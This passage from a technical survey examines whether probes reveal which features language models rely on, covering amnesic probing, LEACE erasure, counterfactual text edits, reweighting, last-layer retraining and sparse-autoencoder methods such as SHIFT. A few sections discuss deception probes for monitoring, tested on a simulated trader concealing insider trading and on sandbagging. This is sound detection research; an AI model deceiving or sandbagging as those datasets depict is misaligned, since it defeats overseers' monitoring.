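Even a probe that detects Spanish and nothing else doesn't show whether the language model relies on Spanish. Suppose the company's fine-tuned model, which sorts submissions into code and prose, computes its score from a two-dimensional hidden state. The first dimension is 1 for code and −1 for prose, and the second is 2 for Spanish and −2 for English. If the output weights are (3, 0), translating a passage leaves the score unchanged. If they are (3, 1), translating it from English into Spanish raises the score by 4. A language probe is perfectly accurate in both cases, because the hidden states are the same and only the output weights differ.

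A middle layer's hidden state affects the output through all the later layers, not just the output weights, so its effect is harder to determine. Researchers can, however, compute how sensitive the model's next-token loss is to small changes in the hidden state. Wang and colleagues did this for the 12 linguistic concepts they tracked through training. They measured how much of the loss gradient lay along the directions of each concept's probe, compared with random directions and with probes for randomly assigned labels. For parts of speech, this share peaked early in training and then declined, although it stayed above the control. The probe's score rose and then levelled off, so it didn't reflect the decline. Gradients describe only small changes, so a low share doesn't prove that the model ignores a concept.

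### Ease of extraction

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tried to predict which feature a model would use before it was fine-tuned. Their motivating example was BERT. After fine-tuning on MultiNLI, BERT treats "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences share all their words. This shortcut works for 90% of the training pairs with such overlap. Yet classifiers can recover who did what to whom from BERT's hidden states with over 90% accuracy, so the information needed for a better rule was available.

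They hypothesized that models prefer features that are easy to extract, and measured ease with description length, which Voita and Titov (2020) had introduced to probing in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. Description length is the number of bits needed to send a list of labels to someone who already has the texts. The sender transmits a first block of labels, trains a classifier on it, uses the classifier's predictions to compress the next block, and then retrains on everything sent so far. A label to which the classifier gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and 0.15 bits at p = 0.9. A feature that the classifier learns from a few examples therefore has a shorter description than one that takes thousands, even if the final accuracy is the same.

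Lovering and colleagues divided the spurious feature's description length by the target feature's, so a high ratio means the target feature is relatively easy to extract. They trained the whole model while computing these lengths, so their measure is a probe only in a loose sense.

For the main experiment, the researchers generated sentences from templates and fine-tuned models to judge whether each was grammatical. The target feature might be whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious one whether the sentence was long or began with a word such as "often". Each of the 20 datasets began with 2,000 sentences that had both features or neither. They then introduced sentences with only the spurious feature, at rates from 0.1% to 50%, and recorded the lowest rate at which the model solved the task almost perfectly.

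The easier the target was relative to the spurious feature, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation between the ratio and the required rate was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was the easier feature, models could learn it without any counterexamples. For RoBERTa, the spurious feature's description length alone predicted the required rate almost as well as the ratio did (−0.73).

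These are correlations over 20 artificial datasets, and Lovering and colleagues note that they haven't shown extractability to be the cause. Their measure also resembles the outcome it predicts, since both involve training all of the model's weights. A probe on frozen hidden states may predict that outcome less well. The 37-feature experiment suggested this, because its probe and its fine-tuned models ranked the features differently.

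*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) finds that models that learn from rewards instead of labels are also biased towards features that are easier to extract. But *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) measures the description length of word overlap and negation in models whose training was meant to stop them from using these shortcuts, and reports that the shortcuts had become easier to extract. Ease of extraction before fine-tuning may help predict what a model will learn, but afterwards it is a poor guide to what the model uses.

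### The angle between two probes

Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes a measure that researchers can compute during fine-tuning. The measure is the absolute cosine similarity between the weight vectors of two logistic regression probes on the same hidden states, one for the task label and one for the shortcut. Singh hypothesizes that a shortcut does the most harm when the two directions become aligned in the later layers, and much less when it is decodable along a separate direction.

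Singh fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on data with one of three shortcuts:

- **Capitalisation.** Negative sentences from SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, are in capitals and positive ones in lower case.
- **Speaker prefix.** Positive SST-2 sentences begin with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:".
- **Word overlap.** MultiNLI pairs in which the first sentence implies the second usually share many words, and other pairs usually share few.

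In the table, the shortcut accompanies the label in 99% of the training data. The gap is the model's accuracy on test data where the shortcut always predicts the label, minus its accuracy where the shortcut is absent or uninformative. The cosines are approximate ranges over training.

| Shortcut | Model | Gap (percentage points) | Cosine in later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | Llama | 51 | 0.26–0.28 |
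| Capitalisation | Gemma | 39 | 0.31–0.34 |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 30 | 0.09–0.15 |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 15 | 0.08–0.14 |
| Word overlap | Llama | 15 | 0.10–0.15 |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 14 | 0.06–0.11 |

Capitalisation has the highest cosines and reduces accuracy the most. Without the shortcut, Llama's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 49.0%, which is about chance. The cosine doesn't explain the other results, though. Llama's gap is twice as large for the speaker prefix as for word overlap, even though their cosines are almost the same.

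The problem is clearer in a further run with more training data. Llama's cosine for the speaker prefix ended at 0.007, so the two directions were almost perpendicular, but the gap was still 14.0 points, compared with 15.0 for word overlap. Singh treats the speaker prefix as a negative control, but Llama clearly used this shortcut, because it lost 14 points without it.

This is probably because the cosine is computed without the model's output weights. In the example at the start of this section, ideal probes for code and language have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. But a model with output weights (3, 1) uses both features, which shows that two directions can affect the same output without being aligned with each other.

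The cosines are also uncertain. On the sentiment task, Singh had only 100 examples for fitting and testing the probes, in a space with more than a thousand dimensions, so the weight vectors depend heavily on which examples are in the sample. The main results come from a single random seed. An appendix adds accuracy and cosine curves, labeled "illustrative", for three more seeds.

Singh then added a penalty during fine-tuning that discourages the alignment. On test data without a useful shortcut, accuracy for capitalisation rose from 69.6% to 79.6% in Llama and from 61.2% to 71.2% in Gemma. For word overlap, it rose from 80.2% to 90.2% in Llama and from 81.3% to 91.3% in Gemma. All four gains are exactly 10.0 points, and both speaker-prefix scores fell by exactly 0.2. With 2,000 test examples, each worth 0.05 points, such agreement across models and tasks would be very unlikely to occur by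 chance. The appendix doesn't explain it, and the additional seeds don't cover these results. Until someone reproduces them, they can't count as evidence that reducing the cosine reduces reliance on a shortcut.

### Removing what the probe finds

Another approach is to delete the information from the hidden states and see whether the model performs worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed this test using a method called iterative null-space projection:

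1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Remove each hidden state's component along the classifier's weight vector w, which gives h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w. Now w·h′ is zero for every text, so this classifier can no longer distinguish them.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered hidden states. If it finds the property along another direction, remove that direction too.
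4. Continue until a new classifier does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.
5. Pass the altered hidden states to the rest of the model and measure its performance on the main task.

Removing any directions could harm the model, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. One removes the same number of random directions. The other gives the model the correct labels for the property as extra inputs and retrains the layer that predicts words. If performance recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the damage.

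They applied the test to BERT's last layer, where BERT predicts words with about 94% accuracy when it can see the word in question.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
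| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries in BERT's hidden states, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy barely correlated with how much removing a property hurt performance (0.085), though six is a small sample for a correlation. BERT might have used the phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, which this test would miss.

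The result also depends on the task. When the researchers hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in BERT's original training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and removing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5 points. Removing random directions instead lowered accuracy by 0.3 and 0.4 points, respectively, so BERT apparently made some use of phrase boundaries in this task.

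Another reason the result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret is that the method removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage.

### Damage to a classifier that never used the concept

Removing the probe's direction can test whether the language model uses a concept, but only if that direction represents the concept. Kumar and colleagues showed in a lemma that a probe can put weight on correlated features even when the concept alone would suffice, and they then proved how this affects null-space projection.

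Suppose the company's model instead has output weights (1, 0), so it ignores language, and an auditor trains a language probe on Spanish code and English prose. As in the earlier case of perfect confounding, the probe's weights are proportional to the hidden state of Spanish code, (1, 2). The table shows what happens when the auditor removes this direction.

| Passage | Hidden state | Model's score | After removal | New score |
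|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish code | (1, 2) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| English prose | (−1, −2) | −1 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| English code | (1, −2) | 1 | (1.6, −0.8) | 1.6 |
| Spanish prose | (−1, 2) | −1 | (−1.6, 0.8) | −1.6 |

On the company's data, the model can now do no better than guess. The auditor would wrongly conclude that the model had relied on language. The removal has also made the model depend on language, since code now scores 0 in Spanish and 1.6 in English.

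Kumar and colleagues' Theorem 3.2 covers the general case, where the concept and the task are in separate dimensions. If the probe has weight on both, the first projection mixes them, and later projections can't undo the mixing. If the probe has weight only on the task features, the projection damages those features and leaves the concept untouched. Each further projection shortens the hidden states unless it repeats directions already removed, so enough projections can reduce every hidden state to zero.

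Their experiments tested this without the theorem's assumptions. They trained "clean" classifiers that did not use the concept, as they had for their spuriousness score, and then applied null-space projection to remove the concept. A sound method should not have changed these classifiers' accuracy. On the artificial dataset about number words, accuracy eventually fell to 50% at every level of correlation between task and concept, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger.

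On MultiNLI, removing the concept of negation reduced a clean contradiction classifier to chance accuracy whenever negation and contradiction were correlated. In two Twitter datasets, the concepts were the author's gender and race, and the tasks were detecting mentions of other users and classifying sentiment. The clean classifiers fell below 60% accuracy whenever task and concept were correlated.

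Stopping the removal early doesn't reliably help. When number words and sentence length agreed in 80% of examples, the classifier's accuracy began to drop at the seventh projection. By then, editing a sentence's length changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, a larger change than before the removal started.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing will wrongly indicate that models use such concepts. Elazar and colleagues' controls would not necessarily reveal the error. In the Spanish example, removing a random direction would usually lower the model's accuracy less than removing (1, 2), so the result would pass the first control. It would also pass the second, because "Spanish" predicts "code" perfectly in the company's data, and giving back the language labels would therefore restore the model's accuracy there.

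### More precise erasure

Null-space projection removes far more from the hidden states than later methods of erasing a concept. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that prevents every linear classifier from detecting a concept while changing the hidden states as little as possible. The formula relies on the fact that the classes have the same mean hidden state if and only if no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess.

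LEACE rescales the hidden states so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation, removes the direction that separates the class means, and reverses the rescaling. For a concept with two values, this amounts to

r(h) = h − a(z − z̄)

where z is the score of a linear discriminant classifier for the concept, z̄ is its average, and a is its activation pattern. The weights determine how much to remove from each hidden state, and the pattern determines the direction in which to remove it.

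In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of Elazar and colleagues' experiments with the newer methods, mean projection and LEACE. When they used null-space projection, removing random directions did more damage than removing information about either grammatical relations or detailed parts of speech. Under Elazar and colleagues' original rule, those results are not evidence that the model uses either property.

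LEACE removed 45 directions for detailed parts of speech, compared with 765 for null-space projection. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 71.0% with LEACE, but only to 94.0% when 45 random directions were removed. Accuracy also fell more than in the random control for the other two properties, and giving the labels back restored it to over 96% for all three. Mean projection, which removes one difference between class means per class, did about as well. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues therefore make a good case that BERT uses something in these directions, but neither control can distinguish a property from others correlated with it.

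The difficulty remains because LEACE also depends on the correlation in the data. Suppose the auditor finds some crossed examples, so that 90% of the Spanish passages are code and 90% of the English ones are prose, with the same hidden states as before and equal numbers of passages in each language. The linear discriminant now uses only the language dimension, as it should, but its activation pattern is (0.4, 1) because language and code still vary together. LEACE therefore subtracts (0.8, 2) from the hidden state of each Spanish passage and adds it to that of each English one.

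| Passage | Before LEACE | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish code | (1, 2) | (0.2, 0) |
| English prose | (−1, −2) | (−0.2, 0) |
| English code | (1, −2) | (1.8, 0) |
| Spanish prose | (−1, 2) | (−1.8, 0) |

After LEACE, the average is zero for both languages, as the method guarantees. But among code passages alone, 0.2 still indicates Spanish and 1.8 indicates English. The common passages have also moved close to the decision boundary, so a little noise would make a classifier misclassify them even if it never used the passage's language.

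He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that no erasure method can avoid this choice. Suppose erasure makes language linearly undetectable both among code passages and among prose passages. Spanish and English code then have the same mean, m₁, and Spanish and English prose have the same mean, m₀. With the proportions above, the mean of all Spanish passages is 0.9m₁ + 0.1m₀, and the mean of all English passages is 0.1m₁ + 0.9m₀. The difference between them is 0.8(m₁ − m₀). Language is linearly undetectable overall only if this difference is zero, but then code and prose have the same mean and no linear classifier can separate them.

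He et al. try to hide private attributes in image embeddings, but the algebra holds for any vectors. On photographs of faces, the private attribute was still detectable after LEACE among images with the same task label, for all four general vision models they tested. They also studied X-rays of patients with and without a collapsed lung, a diagnosis strongly associated with having a chest tube. After LEACE had erased the presence of a tube overall, it was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

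Their alternative equalises the means separately within each task label. In the Spanish example, this would remove the language dimension and leave the code dimension intact. It requires examples of all four combinations, so it can't help an auditor who has only Spanish code and English prose.

Erasure with LEACE has two further problems, even without a correlation. LEACE blocks only linear classifiers, and the later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they might still recover the concept. If performance doesn't change, the model may still be using the nonlinear information that remains. It is also unclear what a hidden state without a language should represent, since every passage is in some language. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, applies LEACE only to a disease-detection task, where a symptom can be absent. It treats erasure as ill-defined for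 concepts such as gender or occupation, where a change replaces one value with another.

### Editing the text

Editing the input replaces one value with another, and the whole model then processes the new text normally. Such edits can test a model for shortcuts just as they test a probe. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates both the search for shortcuts and these tests for text classifiers.

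The researchers had GPT-4o read MultiNLI sentence pairs without their labels and propose surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. One pattern is whether the second sentence contains a negation word. Of 625 proposals, they kept ten that ran correctly, were not duplicates, and were associated with a label in two separate parts of the data.

GPT-4o then edited pairs to remove a pattern while preserving the logical relation between the sentences. The line of code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a different language model checked that the label was still correct. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a pattern as used if removing it lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label by an average of more than 3 percentage points and the drop was statistically significant.

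BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six, and these results were the same in all three training runs. In BERT, removing a large word overlap lowered the probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 points, and removing negation lowered the probability of "contradiction" by about 8 points. Three patterns that BERT used had no significant effect on RoBERTa. Both models had learned from the same data, so this difference could not have been found by analyzing the dataset alone.

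The pattern most strongly associated with a label failed the test on both models. It combines a word such as "always" in the first sentence with one such as "never" in the second. When it is present, the odds of a contradiction are about ten times as high. Ravuru and Srivastava take this failure as a sign that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses the pattern. The result may not deserve much weight, since there were only 27 edited pairs.

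The average drop in BERT was 7.4 points, about the same as for negation. The researchers estimate that a test this small had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they measured.

A human reviewer found that 6 of 100 accepted edits had failed to keep the correct label, counting an additional dataset of online comments. Some of these edits had softened the meaning, such as by changing "never" to "rarely", which could justifiably lower the probability of a contradiction. GPT-4o also removed several patterns at once when a text contained more than one. As Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge, the measured drop is therefore an upper limit on what any single pattern contributes.

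Editing doesn't always lower the probability, however. In film reviews, the same search found words such as "excellent" and "stupid". When edits removed these words but kept the reviewer's opinion, BERT's probabilities changed by less than 1 point on average, and none of the 13 patterns tested counted as one that BERT uses.

When Ravuru and Srivastava used LEACE on the same film reviews to erase eight of these word patterns from BERT's hidden states, accuracy fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. In amnesic probing, such a drop counts as evidence that BERT relied on the words. The edits suggest that BERT relied instead on the opinion in the review, which the erasure also damaged because "excellent" and a favourable opinion usually occur together. This comparison comes from one model and one training run, but mistaking damage to the opinion for reliance on the words is the error that Kumar and colleagues'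 theorem predicts.

UNMASK can find only shortcuts that can be written as a line of code, which excludes topic and writing style. A probe can detect both, so it could suggest candidates that UNMASK would miss. Testing whether the language model uses them would be harder, because an edit that changes a passage's topic or style can easily also change its correct label.

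## Training probes that rely less on confounders

The options for training a probe that relies less on a confounder depend mainly on whether the confounder is known and whether there are examples from the crossed cells. If both are true, the fix is fairly simple. Without crossed examples, the labels don't distinguish the intended feature from the confounder, so the information needed to separate them has to come from another source.

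### Balancing the four cells

Suppose the training set has 1,000 passages, most of them Spanish code or English prose, and the researcher knows the language of each one. The researcher can multiply each passage's loss by a weight that makes all four cells count equally:

weight = 1,000 / (4 × number of passages in the cell)

| Cell | Passages | Weight of each passage | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
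| Spanish code | 450 | 0.56 | 250 |
| English code | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Spanish prose | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| English prose | 450 | 0.56 | 250 |

Each rare passage now counts nine times as much as a common one. Spanish passages make up half the total weight in both code and prose, so language no longer predicts the label.

In the earlier hidden states, the first dimension is 1 for code and −1 for prose, and the second is 2 for Spanish and −2 for English. Under a very strong L2 penalty, the probe's weights are proportional to the difference between the class means. Before reweighting, the average code passage is at (1, 1.6), because 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6. The weights are therefore proportional to (1, 1.6), and English code at (1, −2) gets a score of 1 − 3.2 = −2.2, so the probe misclassifies it as prose. After reweighting, the average code passage is at (1, 0), so the language weight is zero and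 English code scores the same as Spanish code.

*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to balance classes, which also work for cells: upweighting, subsetting and upsampling. Subsetting here would keep 50 passages per cell and discard the other 800. Upsampling picks a cell at random and then a passage from it, which is equivalent to upweighting on average. Balancing makes estimates less precise, since half the total weight now falls on 100 passages. By a standard formula, the weighted set is equivalent to about 360 equally weighted passages.

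Loss weights can also stop mattering when the probe can separate its training set perfectly. Multiplying a passage's loss by nine is like including nine copies of it, and copies don't change the maximum-margin solution that an unpenalised probe approaches during training. The probe may still rely on language for the 900 common passages and classify the 100 rare ones by features specific to each one. A penalty or early stopping makes the loss weights matter again, and subsetting removes most of the common passages that made language useful.

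There is good evidence that balancing helps on language model hidden states. Balancing nearly removed the systematic effect of the confounders in Klein's sentiment probes, and adding true answers that broke an instruction greatly improved von Klinski and colleagues' lie detector. But balancing deals only with confounders that someone has labelled, and it can't fill an empty cell. If there is no English code, for example, the formula for the weight divides by zero.

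### Refitting the last layer

Balancing became popular in a form that needs only a small balanced set. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed this procedure:

1. Train a network on all the data as usual, ignoring the confounder.
2. Discard the final classification layer and freeze everything else.
3. Fit a logistic regression to the frozen features, using held-out examples with equal numbers from each cell.

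The new layer is effectively a logistic regression probe. Its weights are the average of those fit with an L1 penalty on ten random balanced subsets. The table compares accuracy before and after refitting, with the confounder in brackets.

| Task | Network | Worst cell | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land or water bird | ResNet-50 | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Blond hair (gender) | ResNet-50 | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
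| Relation between sentences in MultiNLI (negation words) | BERT | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comments in CivilComments (groups mentioned) | BERT | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The worst-cell results were close to those of GroupDRO, which needs confounder labels for the whole training set and retrains the whole network. The gains were much larger on images than on text. The text results come from BERT models fine-tuned on the task, so they are only indirect evidence about probes on a general-purpose language model.

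More surprisingly, the networks had already learned the right features. One network was trained only on images of land birds on land and water birds on water. Its accuracy in the worst cell rose from 38.4% to 94% when Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network could recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

They found the same in a harder test, where each image had a handwritten digit above an item of clothing. When the digit always matched the label in training, the network got every example in the worst cell wrong, but a logistic regression trained on its features with balanced data still identified the clothing well. This worked less well when the lower half was a photograph of a car or truck, which is much harder to learn than a digit.

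### When the features are not good enough

Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, worked out when refitting should fail. They analysed a network with two linear layers. In their model, the label follows the concept with some random error of variance η_c², and the confounder follows the label with random error of variance η_s². To minimise its training loss, the network combines the two features and gives the concept a share of

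α = η_s² / (η_c² + η_s²)

The concept's share is 0.9 if the standard deviations are 1 for the label's error and 3 for the confounder's, and 0.1 if they are swapped.

The simplest case is a network that passes only this one mixture to its last layer, so that refitting can only rescale it. Restoring the concept to full strength means multiplying by 1/α, which leaves the confounder with a weight of (1 − α)/α = η_c²/η_s². In the new data the confounder is pure noise with variance η_s², so it adds η_c⁴/η_s² to the squared error. The smallest possible error is η_c², so the total is

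1 + η_c²/η_s²

times the minimum. This is 1.11 in the first case and 10 in the second. Rescaling less can reduce the damage, but then the concept is too weak.

Ye and colleagues prove that, after enough training, refitting brings the error within this factor of the minimum when the confounder is noisier than the concept. When the concept is noisier, they prove that the error can be many times the minimum. Refitting is therefore least reliable when the confounder tracks the training labels more closely than the concept does. This can happen if annotators disagreed about what was harmful but all the examples labeled "harmful" came from one website. In image experiments with this kind of noise, training the network on the labels made its features worse for refitting than they were at the start.

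An ordinary probe avoids this problem because nobody has trained the language model on the probe's labels. But the problem could affect a probe on a model fine-tuned on confounded data. In that case, fitting the probe on the original model's hidden states may work better if the aim is to detect the concept rather than to audit the fine-tuned model.

The balance of the held-out data also matters. Earlier work had reported that refitting helped even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training set. Hill and colleagues tested this on the four datasets in the table and found no improvement over ordinary training. The gains came mainly from better-balanced held-out sets.

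This also explains why some methods work without labels for the confounder. One such method multiplies the loss on each held-out example by a factor proportional to e^(−γp), where p is the original model's probability for the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.05 counts about 37 times as much as one with p = 0.95. A model that relies on language gets most of the crossed examples wrong, so they gain weight without anyone identifying them. Mislabelled examples also gain weight, and reweighting can't help with a cell that has no examples.

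### Contrast pairs

A researcher can also write pairs of texts that differ only in the concept, such as a program with Spanish comments and a Spanish description of what the program does. In the two-dimensional example, the hidden states of this pair are (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and those of an English pair would be (1, −2) and (−1, −2). Each pair contributes one positive and one negative example in the same language, so the pairs balance language and anything else that stays the same within each pair.

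The probe can be trained on the individual texts or on the difference within each pair. Writing h⁺ and h⁻ for the two hidden states, the loss on a difference is

L = −log σ(w·(h⁺ − h⁻))

Here both differences are (2, 0), so language gets no weight. But training on differences can be a disadvantage if the directions for code and language overlap. Individual texts vary in language from pair to pair, so a probe trained on them can adjust its weights to cancel the interference from language. Subtraction removes that variation, so the probe can't learn which direction to avoid.

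Paired examples can't separate a concept from anything that always changes with it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) uses pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" to study how a model chooses between "is" and "are". A probe for plural subjects trained on such pairs could just detect a final "s". It would help to add pairs where neither word ends in "s", such as "child" and "children", or where both do, such as "boss" and "bosses".

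The lie detector trained on truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt failed von Klinski and colleagues' compliance test on Llama, and Noël's directions for evaluation awareness depended heavily on the wording of the contrast. It is therefore safer to build pairs in several ways, so that different features change along with the concept in each set.

### Restricting the probe to part of the hidden state

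If there are no crossed examples, a researcher can instead limit the information the probe can use. Erasure methods remove a direction fitted to the confounder, and BEE's penalty discourages the use of named concepts. A researcher can also keep only the parts of the hidden state that seem likely to generalise.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this with logistic regression probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained the probes on role-played deception, using layer 15 hidden states averaged over each response, and tested them on three other datasets. In two of these, a simulated trader conceals insider trading, either in a report or when asked to confirm it. The third covers sandbagging.

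They represented each hidden state by its coordinates on the first 100 principal components of the training data. If a probe uses only a few of these components, its weight vector lies in their span, so a shift perpendicular to that span doesn't change its score. The table gives the AUROC on the two harder datasets.

| Probe trained on role-play | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
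| Full hidden state | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen using labelled test-domain data | 0.929 | 0.832 |

For the last row, they started with no components and repeatedly added whichever one most improved performance on part of the new dataset, then tested on the rest. This procedure typically selected about 15 components. It needs labels from the new domain, so it estimates what a good choice of components could achieve rather than offering a practical method. The probe's weights still came only from the role-play data, so that data contained enough information for a much better probe.

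Finding those components without labels was harder. Choosing the components with the most variance did much worse on both datasets. Choosing those the role-play probe weighted most heavily was no better than using the full hidden state, so the features that worked best in training were not the ones that transferred.

For the middle row, Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the eight training examples that scored highest on each component and the eight that scored lowest. The model described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how well it should generalise. The highest rating it gave was 6, and they kept the 19 components that received a 6 in two separate runs. On the insider trading report, this closed 78% of the gap between the full hidden state and the best choice, but on sandbagging it closed only 25%. On the third dataset, the ordinary probe already reached 0.874, leaving little room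 for improvement.

The result is promising because people want this kind of probe for monitoring, but it comes from one model and one training set. A comparison with 19 random components would also help, because using fewer dimensions can improve a probe regardless of what they represent.

Principal components also can't separate features that never vary separately. If all the passages are at (1, 2) or (−1, −2), the only component is the mixture of code and language. Real data are less extreme, since some passages contain more Spanish than others, but a component can still combine a concept and its confounder. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on images of birds against different backgrounds. Keeping only the top 20 components of a network's features lowered accuracy in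 the worst cell from 60.2% to 51.3%. Learning a linear transformation that separated birds from backgrounds instead raised it to 78.7%, but this required labels for both.

### Removing features by hand

Sparse autoencoders offer another set of directions to choose from. Marks and colleagues used them in a method called SHIFT, in which a person decides what a classifier should ignore:

1. Find the autoencoder features that most affect the classifier's accuracy on its training data.
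2. Inspect the texts on which each feature is active, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the language model runs.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same data.

Marks and colleagues tested it on the task of classifying short biographies as those of professors or nurses. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. The classifier was a linear probe on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They found 67 features and judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women. The table gives results on test data with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A gender accuracy of 50% means that the predictions are unrelated to gender.

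| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Probe trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Retraining helps even though gender still predicts profession perfectly in the training data, because the hidden states now contain much less information about gender. Choosing features by human judgement also worked well. Choosing 55 features by their measured effect on gender predictions, which requires balanced data, gave the same 88.5% accuracy on profession but lower accuracy in the worst cell (62.9%).

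However, the task may have been too easy. A later critique, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, shows that most of the improvement came from ten features at the model's input, before any layer had processed the text. Removing only these gave 72.3% accuracy in the worst cell, compared with 58.5% for removing only the other 45. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the training texts and then training a probe on layer 1, without using an autoencoder, gave 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% in the worst cell.

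Deleting words requires knowing that gender is the problem, whereas SHIFT could reveal a confounder that nobody had suspected. SHIFT should therefore be most useful for confounders that are hard to guess or that no list of words can capture. The experiment on biographies tested neither kind, and the critique suggests trying to improve a deception probe instead.

The result also depends on the autoencoder. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeats the experiment with autoencoders specialised for the subject matter and raises worst-cell accuracy after removal from 76.0% to 88.5%. With retraining, the difference almost disappears (89.0% against 89.5%).

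### The benchmark based on SHIFT

Researchers also turned SHIFT around and used it to measure the quality of autoencoders. The idea is that a better autoencoder should make it easier to remove a confounder without damaging the concept. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) defines the score as

S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

where A_base is the accuracy of the biased probe, A_abl its accuracy after the removal, and A_oracle the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the concept. Marks and colleagues' results without retraining would give (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

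The automated version can avoid human judgement by training a probe for the confounder and removing the n features that contribute most to that probe. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for autoencoders, includes this as "spurious correlation removal", using biographies and Amazon reviews.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that the score often ranks autoencoders wrongly. Chanin used artificial activations built from known features, which made it possible to construct a perfect autoencoder and measure how close 35 trained ones came to it. With ten features removed, the perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of the trained ones. The rank correlation between the score and how well an autoencoder's directions matched the true ones was 0.65 with ten features removed, but fell to −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500. On a real Gemma model, the score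 with 500 features removed got worse as the autoencoders trained.

One possible reason is that a good autoencoder represents a confounder with only a few features, so removing hundreds also removes useful information. Chanin advises against using the benchmark. A high benchmark score is poor evidence that an autoencoder will help to correct a probe. SHIFT itself may still work, because a person using it chooses which features to remove and isn't bound to a fixed number.

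### Penalties, more data and larger probes

Some changes to training need no information about the confounder, but they mostly solve other problems. A stronger L2 penalty reduces overfitting but doesn't distinguish a confounder from the concept the probe is meant to detect. In the example with 1,000 passages, a very strong penalty gave language a larger weight than code. Choosing the penalty using held-out passages from the same source doesn't help, because language predicts the label there too.

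An L2 penalty also favours features with large variance. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show this by rewriting the penalty in terms of principal components. If the probe's score has standard deviation vⱼ along component j, and the data have variance λⱼ along it, the penalty is proportional to

Σ vⱼ² / λⱼ

Moving the score by a given amount is therefore 25 times cheaper along a component with variance 25 than along one with variance 1.

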